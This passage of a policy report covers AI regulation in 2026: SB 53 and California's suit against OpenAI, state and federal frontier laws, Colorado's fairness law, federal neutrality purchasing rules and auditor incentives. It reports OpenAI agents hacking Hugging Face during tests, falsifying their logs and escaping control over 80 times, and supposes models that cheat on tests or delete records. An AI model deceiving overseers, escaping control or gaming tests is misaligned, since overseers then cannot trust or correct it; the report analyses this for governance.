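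The state officials responsible took the view that SB 53 didn't oblige OpenAI to report any of this. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The template lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The Assembly's analysis shows that legislators added some of these limits late, restricting certain categories to incidents that result in harm. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

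The fourth kind of incident requires no injury. Illinois defines it as a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, except in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. The Hugging Face attack arguably qualified, because the agents falsified their logs and OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, not their honesty. But the developer is the first to decide whether an incident meets the definition, and it has an incentive to read the definition narrowly.

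Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. It would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI had opposed both bills, but in August 2026 it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

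*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, as arguing that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals that can't afford the same precautions. This would be a serious problem if the rules applied to every developer, but a minor one if they apply only to those with revenue above $500 million.

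### California's suit

On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. The complaint's caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which both long predate frontier AI. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. It also says OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of every incident.

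In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that Bonta wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

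The caption and the opening summary of the case don't mention SB 53. The statute could still play a supporting role, because California's unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other laws. But Bonta evidently built the case around older and broader law. One likely reason is that SB 53 is of little use to a prosecutor here. It sets no minimum standard for containing a model during tests, its definition of an incident seems to have excluded the attack, and it caps penalties at $1 million per violation. A public nuisance claim, by contrast, lets a judge order a company to remove the danger.

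SB 53 might still help indirectly. The complaint accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies and giving misleading assurances. When a law makes companies publish their policies, prosecutors have a dated text to compare with what the company did, even if they sue under a different law.

However, general law has a serious drawback as an alignment standard, because nobody can know in advance which safeguards a judge will consider adequate, and finding out may take years. OpenAI's competitors are running similar tests now, and they can't learn from the suit how many monitors or barriers are enough. They would get guidance sooner from a specific rule, such as a duty to cut off internet access during cyber tests or to report every escape within 72 hours.

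### Three states without a treaty

California legislated first, and New York and Illinois copied most of its rules. New York's governor has an unusual power to ask for amendments to a bill the legislature has already passed. In October 2025, MultiState (2025) suggested that New York might use this process to bring its bill closer to California's, which would weaken the criticism that states were creating a patchwork of laws. New York later aligned its law with California's, and Illinois then adopted the same template with some additions.

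Developers can meet all three laws mostly by following the strictest version of each duty. One team can prepare every incident report within 72 hours and send it to all three states, and one framework can serve all three. A framework published for California is also available to readers in Texas or Germany. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the outcome a de facto national standard, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, describes an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's description fits these three statutes better. A patchwork could still develop if other states wrote conflicting laws that no single practice could satisfy.

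Illinois also lets developers comply with its law by following a federal rule that the state designates. To qualify, the federal rule must be at least as strict as Illinois law on incident reporting and independent audits, and must address catastrophic risk in an equivalent way. A developer must declare that it will follow the federal rule, and breaking that rule then also violates Illinois law. California and New York have similar clauses, but only Illinois requires the federal rule to include audits.

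### What federal preemption would change

The Trump administration wants a single national policy on AI and opposes state laws that regulate developers. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considers onerous. The order can't override a state statute. That would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. Illinois passed its law six months after the order.

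Congress has so far been reluctant to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That November, 36 attorneys general opposed another attempt to block them through a defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025).

The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, offers the states' supporters more in return. For three years, it would override state laws that "specifically regulate" the development of AI models. It would not affect laws of general application or laws on how companies offer or use AI after release.

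In exchange, the draft would create federal duties much like those in the three states. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* sets out the main differences:

| | State template | Federal draft |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | Illinois only, every year | Within a year of enactment, then every six months |
| Who may audit | Any competent, independent third party | Organisations with a federal licence |
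| What the audit assesses | Compliance and internal controls | Compliance, and whether the developer's precautions are adequate |
| Critical safety incidents | Mostly require actual harm; include deception of the developer | Don't require actual harm; leave out deception of the developer |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million or $3 million per violation | Up to $1 million per violation, with each day a separate violation |

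The audit would be a large improvement because an auditor could find company B's vague plan inadequate. The Commerce Department could also set a minimum quality for frameworks, and a developer that went 90 days without a framework could owe up to $90 million. But the draft has an important gap, according to Bullock, because it doesn't clearly require a developer to act when its auditor finds its precautions inadequate.

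The draft's change to incident reporting would help alignment by not requiring that anyone be hurt, so the Hugging Face attack might have been reportable. But it would also set alignment back by dropping the only category that directly describes a misaligned model, which is a model deceiving its own developer.

The main argument for a federal law is that federal agencies have far more money and technical staff than any state, and decades of experience writing complex rules. The draft would give $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that would license the auditors. Bullock adds that without legislation the federal government will improvise. In June, its use of export controls effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to its Fable 5 model. According to *OpenAI's Push on Regulation* (Willing, 2026), OpenAI also wants mandatory national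 rules and has backed "compatible" state laws as a possible basis for them.

Opponents mainly object to how much state law the draft would remove. Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice, which would put at risk any law a company could obey only by changing how it trains a model. That might include child-safety rules for chatbots and Colorado's law on automated decisions. If the draft became law in 2027, states also couldn't respond to new dangers in model development until about 2030, even though they have so far found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws. Bullock would support a version that displaced only the three frontier laws, but considers the current draft worse than nothing.

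Preemption would probably not block California's suit against OpenAI, because the draft exempts laws of general application, such as the unfair competition and public nuisance laws behind the suit. A developer could therefore escape SB 53 and still face a state judge's order about how it tests its models. Such orders are the least predictable kind of state regulation, which weakens the argument that preemption would provide certainty.

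Congress could get most of the benefit of preemption without overriding state laws by using the equivalence clauses already in them. If it passed a strong federal law with audits, developers could comply with that law alone, and the state laws would remain as a fallback in case the federal government failed to enforce it. This would address the complaint about duplicated paperwork, though states could still add new duties, and it would not satisfy those who object to state regulation in principle.

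The November 2026 elections did not change the three state laws. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The new Congress takes office two days later, and any bill the old Congress hasn't passed by then lapses, so supporters of preemption will almost certainly have to start again.

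## Two conflicting American fairness rules: Colorado's duty of care and the federal demand for neutral models

The frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois don't cover fairness. In 2024 Colorado passed a law that made companies responsible for preventing discrimination by their AI systems, but replaced it before it took effect. Meanwhile, the federal government began requiring the language models it buys to be politically neutral. Colorado's original law was meant to protect people from unjustified differences in treatment, while the federal rule mainly protects viewpoints.

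### Colorado's duty of care

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined algorithmic discrimination as any condition in which using an AI system results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of a protected trait, such as age, race, religion or sex. The word "unlawful" meant that the definition covered disparate treatment and disparate impact only where other laws already prohibited them, so the Act mainly gave companies a new duty to look for discrimination.

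The duty applied to "high-risk" systems, which made or substantially contributed to decisions about people in eight fields, including employment, lending, housing and health care. A frontier model would be part of a high-risk system if a bank used it to assess borrowers, but not if someone asked it about history.

Developers and deployers of these systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact every year, and again within 90 days of a substantial modification. The assessment had to analyse the risks of discrimination, describe the steps taken against them and list any metrics used. The Act didn't choose a metric or set a limit, so a company could have used the impact ratio or another metric.

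A company that met these requirements gained a rebuttable presumption that it had taken reasonable care. The attorney general would then have had to show otherwise, much as a European regulator must when a company has followed a harmonised standard. The Colorado General Assembly's *SB24-205* (2024), the bill as introduced, also described a defence for companies that followed a recognised risk framework and took specified measures to find and correct violations. Deployers could use ISO/IEC 42001 as a guide for their risk programmes, though the European Commission later rejected it as a substitute for its own standard.

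Governor Jared Polis signed the Act with reservations about its "complex compliance regime". The Act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. Attempts to rewrite it failed in 2025, and Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) gives a later start date of 30 June.

### xAI's lawsuit

On 9 April 2026 xAI, the developer of Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), the company made six claims under the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause, the Due Process Clause and the Equal Protection Clause. It argued that building a model is a form of expression and that the Act would force developers to change truthful outputs to suit the state's views on subjects such as racial justice.

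This argument is harder to apply to a hiring score than to an essay. The Act regulated decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters, and most of what Grok writes for its users plays no part in them. A state can usually forbid an employer to reject applicants for being women, even when the employer does so in words. xAI would have had a stronger case if a regulator had used the Act to demand changes to a model's general answers, but no regulator ever had the chance to do so.

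Two weeks later the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) calls this the first federal move to invalidate a state AI law under President Trump's December 2025 executive order. The department argued that Colorado's law against discrimination would itself cause discrimination. It said companies facing liability for unequal results would adjust their systems until the results were equal, so that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".

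An exception in the Act also strengthened both plaintiffs' arguments. Using a system solely to expand an applicant pool "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination" did not count as algorithmic discrimination. xAI said this codified discrimination. On a narrower reading, the exception let an employer advertise to people who rarely apply, but did not let it choose among applicants by race. The text supports this reading, since expanding a pool is different from selecting from it, but a court could fairly ask why a state should favour one purpose over others.

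The department's prediction about incentives is plausible, because a company can't know in advance which disparities a court will find unlawful, and equal results are the safest defence. But the Act required companies to take care and did not require equal results. A company could also reduce a disparity without considering anyone's race or sex, for example by dropping a question that has nothing to do with the job. The department's theory is much weaker when applied to that kind of change.

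### What Colorado kept

The Colorado General Assembly passed a replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), by large majorities in both houses, and Polis signed it on 14 May 2026. The law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 and regulates "automated decision-making technology", which includes AI models and some simpler software.

| | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of reasonable care against discrimination | Yes | No |
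| Risk-management programme | Yes | No |
| Impact assessments | Every year and after major changes | No |
| Reporting discovered discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | No |
| Developer's documents for deployers | Yes, including how it tested for discrimination | Yes, on uses, training data and limitations |
| Notice that a system is in use | Yes | Yes |
| Information after an unfavourable decision | The principal reasons and the system's role | The decision and the system's role, within 30 days |
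| Correction of wrong personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Challenge to the decision | Appeal | Human review, where commercially reasonable |

The human reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision, and must consider the primary evidence rather than default to the system's output. An applicant can correct a wrong date of employment, but the Act doesn't require a company to correct a score or prediction.

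The new Act covers a system if its output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, including by ranking people. This is much broader than New York City's test, so some employers that don't need an audit there would have to notify applicants in Colorado.

A frontier developer could still fall outside the Act when another company builds its model into a hiring tool. The maker of a component is exempt if the other company integrated it without the maker's actual knowledge. General chatbots are also exempt if nobody markets or configures them for such decisions and their usage policy prohibits that use. According to Byte Back (2026), the draft rules that the attorney general published on 11 August would extend obligations to "midstream" developers, which may bring in more of the companies between the model and the employer. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed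 Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) adds that the drafts offered two competing tests for whether a tool is covered, and that the choice between them will determine whether some of the most common recruiting tools are covered.

Supporters of the replacement argued that the old Act was too complex and burdensome. EPIC, a privacy organisation, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that legislators removed important safety and testing requirements, exempted many likely users of these systems and left individuals unable to sue under the Act. The law firm Goodwin is more optimistic in *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). It points out that the new Act removes some exemptions for banks and other regulated businesses, and that its liability rules may lead companies to test for bias anyway.

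Those rules apply when someone sues under an existing anti-discrimination law. A court divides liability between the developer and the deployer according to fault. The developer can be liable if the deployer used the tool as intended, and neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. This gives a developer good reason to know how its tool treats different groups.

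But people have to notice discrimination before they can sue, and individual notices are a poor way to reveal it. Suppose a tool rejects 70% of men and 82% of women. Each rejected woman could receive an accurate account of the tool's role and still not know that the rates differ. Only someone who compares the decisions can find the gap, and the new Act doesn't require anyone to compare them. Legislators could have dropped the paperwork and kept a duty to compare results by group once a year.

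### A law nobody can enforce yet

A court order now protects companies from enforcement of both Acts. On 27 April a magistrate judge approved a stay agreed to by xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser. Weiser may not investigate or act on any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order blocking a law. The stay also covers any replacement passed in the same legislative session.

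xAI had not filed that request by mid-November. The order gives it 28 days after "final adoption of rulemaking implementing SB24-205 or any legislation" that replaces it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) counted from the new law itself and expected a filing by 11 June. The docket fits the other reading, in which the period starts with the final rules. Weiser held a hearing on the draft rules in October and must adopt final ones by 1 January.

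If he adopted them on 31 December and the court ruled on 30 April, the order would shield violations up to 14 May, four and a half months after the Act takes effect. Since only the attorney general can enforce the Act, companies could ignore the new notices during that time with little risk, though they could still face claims under ordinary anti-discrimination law.

EPIC thinks the repeal may have made some or all of xAI's claims moot, which seems right for the claims about the duty of care. xAI might instead argue that the mandatory notices compel speech, but a requirement to tell people that a company used software on them is much easier to defend. The old Act has remained a political target since its repeal. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal in July, two months after the repeal, specifically mentioned the Colorado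 law.

### Neutrality as a condition of purchase

Federal agencies can decide what software they buy without a new statute. In July 2025, Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directed them to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully, prioritising accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means being a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of ideological dogmas.

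The neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. This exception makes the principle partly a disclosure rule, because a developer that built in a political slant might comply by describing it openly.

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into instructions in December 2025. Memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), works through contracts as follows:

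1. The agency puts the two principles into every new request for a language model. It should also add them to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them.
2. The vendor supplies a minimum set of documents: an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card (a summary of how the developer trained and tested the product), and guidance for users. It must also give users a way to report outputs that violate the principles.
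3. The agency may ask for more, such as the standing instructions given to the model, its content filters or the results of bias tests.
4. Agency staff report outputs that they think violate the principles.
5. The contract makes the relevant requirements "material" to eligibility and payment. If the vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can then terminate the contract for default.

These terms have force because they are material. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) warns contractors that failing to meet a material requirement could also lead to exclusion from federal contracts or liability under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money. But the firm notes that the memorandum doesn't ban any particular model. It also doesn't apply to national security systems or to models that agencies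 obtain under free, open-source licences, and it expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

### The Energy Department's clause

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), an acquisition letter dated 8 May, contains a clause for contracts in which AI is a predominant part of the purchase. The clause also binds subcontractors, but the department has so far excluded its management and operating contracts.

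The clause is stricter than the executive order in one respect. The order's ban covers only what developers intentionally encode, while the department requires that a system "not systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. A model that acquired a slant from its training data, against its developer's wishes, could therefore comply with the order's ban but breach the contract.

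The contractor must test for bias, repeat its checks at least annually unless the department sets another schedule, and give the department summaries on request. If the department finds a material failure, it can send a written notice with a deadline for correcting it. A contractor that misses the deadline may lose payment for the affected work, have functions suspended, receive a bad performance record or lose the contract. This range of penalties is useful because a department that relies on a model every day may be reluctant to switch it off.

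The clause sets no permitted level of bias. It also doesn't make clear who writes the tests, because it refers to "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites". A vendor that writes the questions can choose ones its model does well on. If officials write them, a change of administration could change what counts as neutral.

Government purchasing is still a fast and flexible way to enforce a standard. The government can try out terms on its own purchases, and a developer that dislikes them can decline to sell. Because developers usually sell much the same model to everyone, the terms may also affect the version the public gets. An agency could therefore put pressure on political speech through a contract dispute that the public never sees. Publishing the tests and every notice of non-compliance would reduce that danger.

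### Measuring political neutrality

M-26-04 mentions tests that use "prompt pairs". A tester asks for an essay in favour of a higher minimum wage, then for one against it, and compares the length, quality and willingness of the two answers. Anthropic published a test of this kind in November 2025, with 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. A Claude model graded the answers for even-handedness, for acknowledging opposing views and for refusals. The scores for even-handedness were:

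| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Newer models have since replaced all six, but the method remains useful. To its credit, Anthropic released it publicly even though two competitors' models scored higher than its own. The one-point gap between the two Claude models could easily be due to chance. Anthropic's grader and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of the pairs, while human graders agreed with one another only 85% of the time. The AI graders were therefore more consistent, but they may share a bias because developers train them on much of the same text.

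OpenAI's test, from October 2025, used about 500 questions on 100 topics, each asked in five ways from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model graded the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view;
- escalating the user's political language;
- expressing political opinions of its own;
- covering only one side;
- refusing without good reason.

OpenAI found that its models were close to objective on neutral questions and moderately biased on emotionally charged ones. Strongly liberal wording had the largest effect. By OpenAI's measure, GPT-5 was about 30% less biased than earlier models. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed any political bias, but most conversations aren't about politics. If one response in 100 were political, up to 1% of political responses could be biased.

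Both companies designed the test, ran it and had an AI model grade it. In an earlier, more independent study, *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked about 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left. Asking a model to be neutral reduced the perceived slant. These results are compatible with the companies' scores, because a model can argue equally well for either side on request and still lean one way when it isn't asked to take a side.

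If public perception is the legal standard and most people believe something false, the truthful answer that the first federal principle requires will look slanted to them. Paired prompts have the same problem, because a model should respond differently to requests to explain why vaccines cause autism and why they don't. Someone therefore has to decide which questions have two reasonable sides, and that decision is political.

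A single score can also hide the direction of bias. Suppose a model handles 940 of 1,000 pairs evenly, for a score of 94%. If 35 of the other 60 favor the left and 25 favor the right, an unbiased model would show a gap at least that large about one time in four. If the split is 55 to 5, the model almost certainly has a systematic lean. The Energy Department's clause prohibits systematic bias, so its tests should report the direction of each uneven pair. They should also report refusals, since a model could otherwise score well by refusing both sides.

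### One hiring assistant under four rules

Suppose a company sells a hiring assistant built on a frontier model. Among 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants, it recommends 300 men and 180 women for interviews, an impact ratio of 0.6. The company finds that the assistant marks applicants down for career breaks, which more of the women have taken, and that these breaks don't predict how well people do the job.

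The vendor could remove the penalty for everyone, and the assistant might then recommend 285 men and 240 women, a ratio of 0.84. Or it could keep the penalty and lower the cut-off score for women until the assistant recommends 300 of each.

| | Remove the penalty for everyone | Lower the cut-off for women |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 Act | Good evidence of reasonable care | Probably unlawful differential treatment |
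| Colorado's 2026 Act | Allowed but not required | Not addressed; anti-discrimination law decides |
| Federal principles, if an agency buys the tool | Probably compliant | Probably a breach if hidden |
| EU non-discrimination law | Lawful, and probably required | Unlawful if automatic |

Lowering the cut-off for women is unlawful almost everywhere. Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests, and an AI score probably counts as one. Disclosing the lower cut-off might satisfy the neutrality principle, but it wouldn't remedy the Title VII violation. EU law allows some positive action. The Court of Justice accepted in *Marschall* (1997) that an employer may prefer a woman over an equally qualified man if it assesses each candidate individually, but in *Abrahamsson* (2000) it rejected a rule that preferred women over better-qualified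 men. An automatic lower cut-off would be unlawful under these rulings.

Removing the penalty for everyone is acceptable under all four rules. In the EU, the penalty would be indirect discrimination unless the employer could show that it was an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim, which is difficult if career breaks predict nothing. The Energy Department's clause might also require removing it, because contractors must test for "demographic" as well as ideological bias and fix material cases. The clause was written to implement an order against "woke AI", but it requires more on this point than Colorado's new Act.

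The rules conflict if career breaks slightly predict performance. Removing the penalty would make the assistant a little less accurate and its results more equal. An EU court would ask whether the employer could achieve its aim with less harm to women, and might well require the change. Colorado's old Act would also have pushed companies to remove the penalty if its impact was unlawful. The Justice Department objects to that sort of pressure in its argument against Colorado, and an agency might object that the vendor had suppressed accurate information for a social goal. Yet Title VII still allows claims over unjustified disparate impact, so the disagreement also exists within federal law.

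Most of the remaining difference is in emphasis or scope. The federal principles govern what agencies buy, not how a private employer in Colorado hires. A developer can meet them with a politically even-handed model and still help its customers check for unequal results. It could also offer different settings for different jurisdictions, but it may have to disclose them. M-26-04 lets agencies request, among other documents, a description of any changes a vendor made to comply with the rules of a government other than the federal one. A change made for the EU or Colorado could therefore come up in federal contract negotiations, even though no federal rule prohibits it.

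## An industry standards authority and private auditors

Colorado and the federal government each tried to write a fairness rule. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to write safety standards with no government involved, through a private body tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or in early 2027.

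*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Authority would write standards for pre-release tests and incident reports, and decide how outside auditors qualify for certification. None of these tasks concerns fairness, and how far they cover alignment would depend on what the tests measure and which incidents count. Reports on the plan don't describe any power to enforce the standards. As of early December, the companies don't appear to have launched the Authority or published any rules for it.

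The companies had originally wanted federal oversight. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body that industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella, OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk praised the plan. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, Stan reports, and the three companies carried on alone. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against an industry standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

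### How FINRA regulates brokers

The companies' model for the authority is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. Firms that deal with the public must join and fund it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, supervises FINRA.

FINRA's staff draft a rule and its board approves it. The board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). FINRA then files the rule with the SEC, which normally invites public comment before approving or rejecting it. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules, though it rarely does.

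FINRA's examiners inspect member firms, and its enforcement staff bring cases against those that break the rules. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, a record at the time, partly for giving customers false or misleading information. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court. The harshest penalty is expulsion, which ends a firm's brokerage business because membership is compulsory.

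| | FINRA | Planned Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Government supervisor | SEC | None |
| Approval of rules | SEC | No outside approval |
| Checks on members | Its own examiners | Would set standards for tests and certify outside auditors; no known power to inspect |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Unsettled |
| Appeals | SEC, then federal courts | Unsettled |

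Suppose the Authority required developers to hold back any model that cheated in more than 5% of test runs, and one of OpenAI's models exceeded that limit. OpenAI could release it anyway. The Authority might expel the company, but OpenAI could keep selling the model.

The founders could partly fix this by signing contracts that commit them to pay fines or accept an arbitrator's decision about a release. However, a company could leave when its contract ran out, and a developer that never signed one would not be bound by it.

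Government buyers, insurers and courts could also give the standards force. Thomas suggests that the executive branch could buy only from developers that follow standards approved by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models. Insurers could set the same condition for coverage. Courts often treat industry standards as evidence of what reasonable care requires, so the Authority's rules might give developers some of the guidance they can't get from California's lawsuit. Lenient rules would then be a concern, because a developer could cite them in its defence.

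Thomas argues that a proper FINRA for AI needs a statute that makes membership compulsory and the rules binding. The statute should also let the supervisor act if the industry body writes one adequate set of rules and then stops. The supervisor could request a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the response was inadequate. Developers would then have a reason to keep writing rules, since they would prefer to do it themselves.

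### Governments that license auditors

Another design has several private auditors instead of one industry regulator. A government sets the outcomes and licenses "independent verification organisations" to check whether developers achieve them. It would work roughly as follows:

1. A legislature or agency decides what models must achieve, such as a maximum rate of deception.
2. Private organisations apply for a licence and explain how they would test for it.
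3. A developer chooses one of the licensed organisations and pays it.
4. The organisation tests the model, issues a certificate if it passes, and checks it again as it changes.
5. The government reviews the organisations and withdraws the licences of those that do poor work.

This approach is attractive because officials keep the value judgement and leave the testing to specialists. If two organisations find different ways to detect deception, the government can compare the methods before making either compulsory. Illinois's audits, by contrast, mainly check whether a company followed its own plan.

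An early version of California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general grant private bodies renewable three-year licences to certify AI models. Each body would have certified models under its own plan for keeping risk acceptable. If a certified model later injured someone or damaged property, its developer could have used the certificate as a defence in court. The bill did not pass in 2025.

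Protecting certified developers from liability would give them a reason to volunteer for audits, but it could leave injured people without compensation. Suppose an agent built on a certified model deletes a hospital's records and the hospital sues the developer. If the certificate is a complete defence, the hospital bears the loss even if the auditor missed an obvious fault. A rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care would be safer, because the hospital could still win by showing that the developer had been careless. The protection should also lapse if the developer withheld evidence from the auditor.

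Virginia has taken a smaller step. Its SB 384 directs state officials to evaluate the feasibility and likely effects of licensing such organisations, according to DLA Piper. The federal Great American AI Act would license them, but it remains a discussion draft.

### What an auditor gains by being lenient

The weak point is step 3, in which the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Suppose an auditor earns a profit of $1 million a year from a developer, expects to keep it as a client for five years, and then finds a serious fault. If reporting the fault honestly would raise the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points, it would cost the auditor an expected $2 million in profit (0.4 × $5 million).

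Hiding the fault is also risky, because if the auditor were caught, it would lose its licence and other business worth, say, $10 million. But if the chance of being caught is only 5%, the expected cost of hiding the fault is $500,000, and an auditor that cared only about money would hide it.

Most auditors could favor a developer without lying. They could agree to a narrower scope, accept the developer's explanation of a bad result, or describe a serious fault as a "recommendation". Competition makes this worse. If one of four auditors becomes known for easy audits, developers with something to hide will move to it, and the other three will see that they are losing clients by being strict.

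Competition could also reward strict auditors, because a developer with a good model wants a certificate that customers trust, but only if customers can tell a strict auditor from a lenient one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that customers need to know which safeguards an auditor examined, which it left out, and whether it helped design them. Desai's company sells AI audits and would probably gain from formal qualifications for auditors, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

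The best evidence comes from pollution control. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, which they published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Gujarat required certain industrial plants to have environmental audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on 473 plants and moved about half of them, chosen at random, to a new system:

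- The plants no longer chose their auditors, who got their assignments at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements (a "back-check").
- In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, such as soot. The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. This more accurate reporting also led the plants they audited to cut their pollution.

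The first three changes correspond to terms in the example. Under random assignment and central payment, an auditor no longer loses a client by reporting honestly, so the $2 million cost of honesty disappears. Back-checks raise the chance of catching a false report. If a second team repeated one audit in four and always caught hidden faults, the expected cost of hiding one would rise from $500,000 to at least $2.5 million. That would deter the auditor even if the developer still chose the auditor. But the trial introduced the three changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

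The results may also not carry over fully to frontier AI. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors, while only a handful of companies train frontier models and few organisations can audit them. After excluding auditors with conflicts of interest or without the necessary security clearance, a government might have only one or two left to draw from. It could then appoint auditors for fixed, non-renewable terms, so that a developer couldn't dismiss one after a bad report.

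Back-checks would also be harder. A second team could rerun an auditor's tests and compare the rates of misconduct, just as engineers can measure the same chimney twice, and this would expose invented or selectively reported results. Rerunning tests would help less with a broad judgement, such as METR's conclusion that risk was low mainly because models were not very capable, since two honest experts might disagree about that.

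Central payment is the easiest remedy to copy, and the planned Authority could adopt it without any new law. Its members could pay into a common fund and let the Authority assign certified auditors and order some repeat audits. Whether the founders agree to stop choosing their own auditors would be a good early test of how serious the plan is.

### Industry expertise and industry influence

An industry body could recruit people whom governments struggle to hire. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, and doubts that Congress would ever let civil servants earn that much. The EU's AI Office has the same difficulty. Staff on loan from the developers could keep the body's technical committees up to date, although Thomas wants its permanent staff to answer only to its board.

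Speed is another advantage. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues that frontier AI moves much faster than conventional federal rulemaking. An industry committee could replace a test within weeks if models learned to recognise it. A private body also isn't limited to one country. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic ran the same tests before every release, users in Nairobi would benefit as much as users in New York. But the standards would not apply to Chinese developers unless they chose to join.

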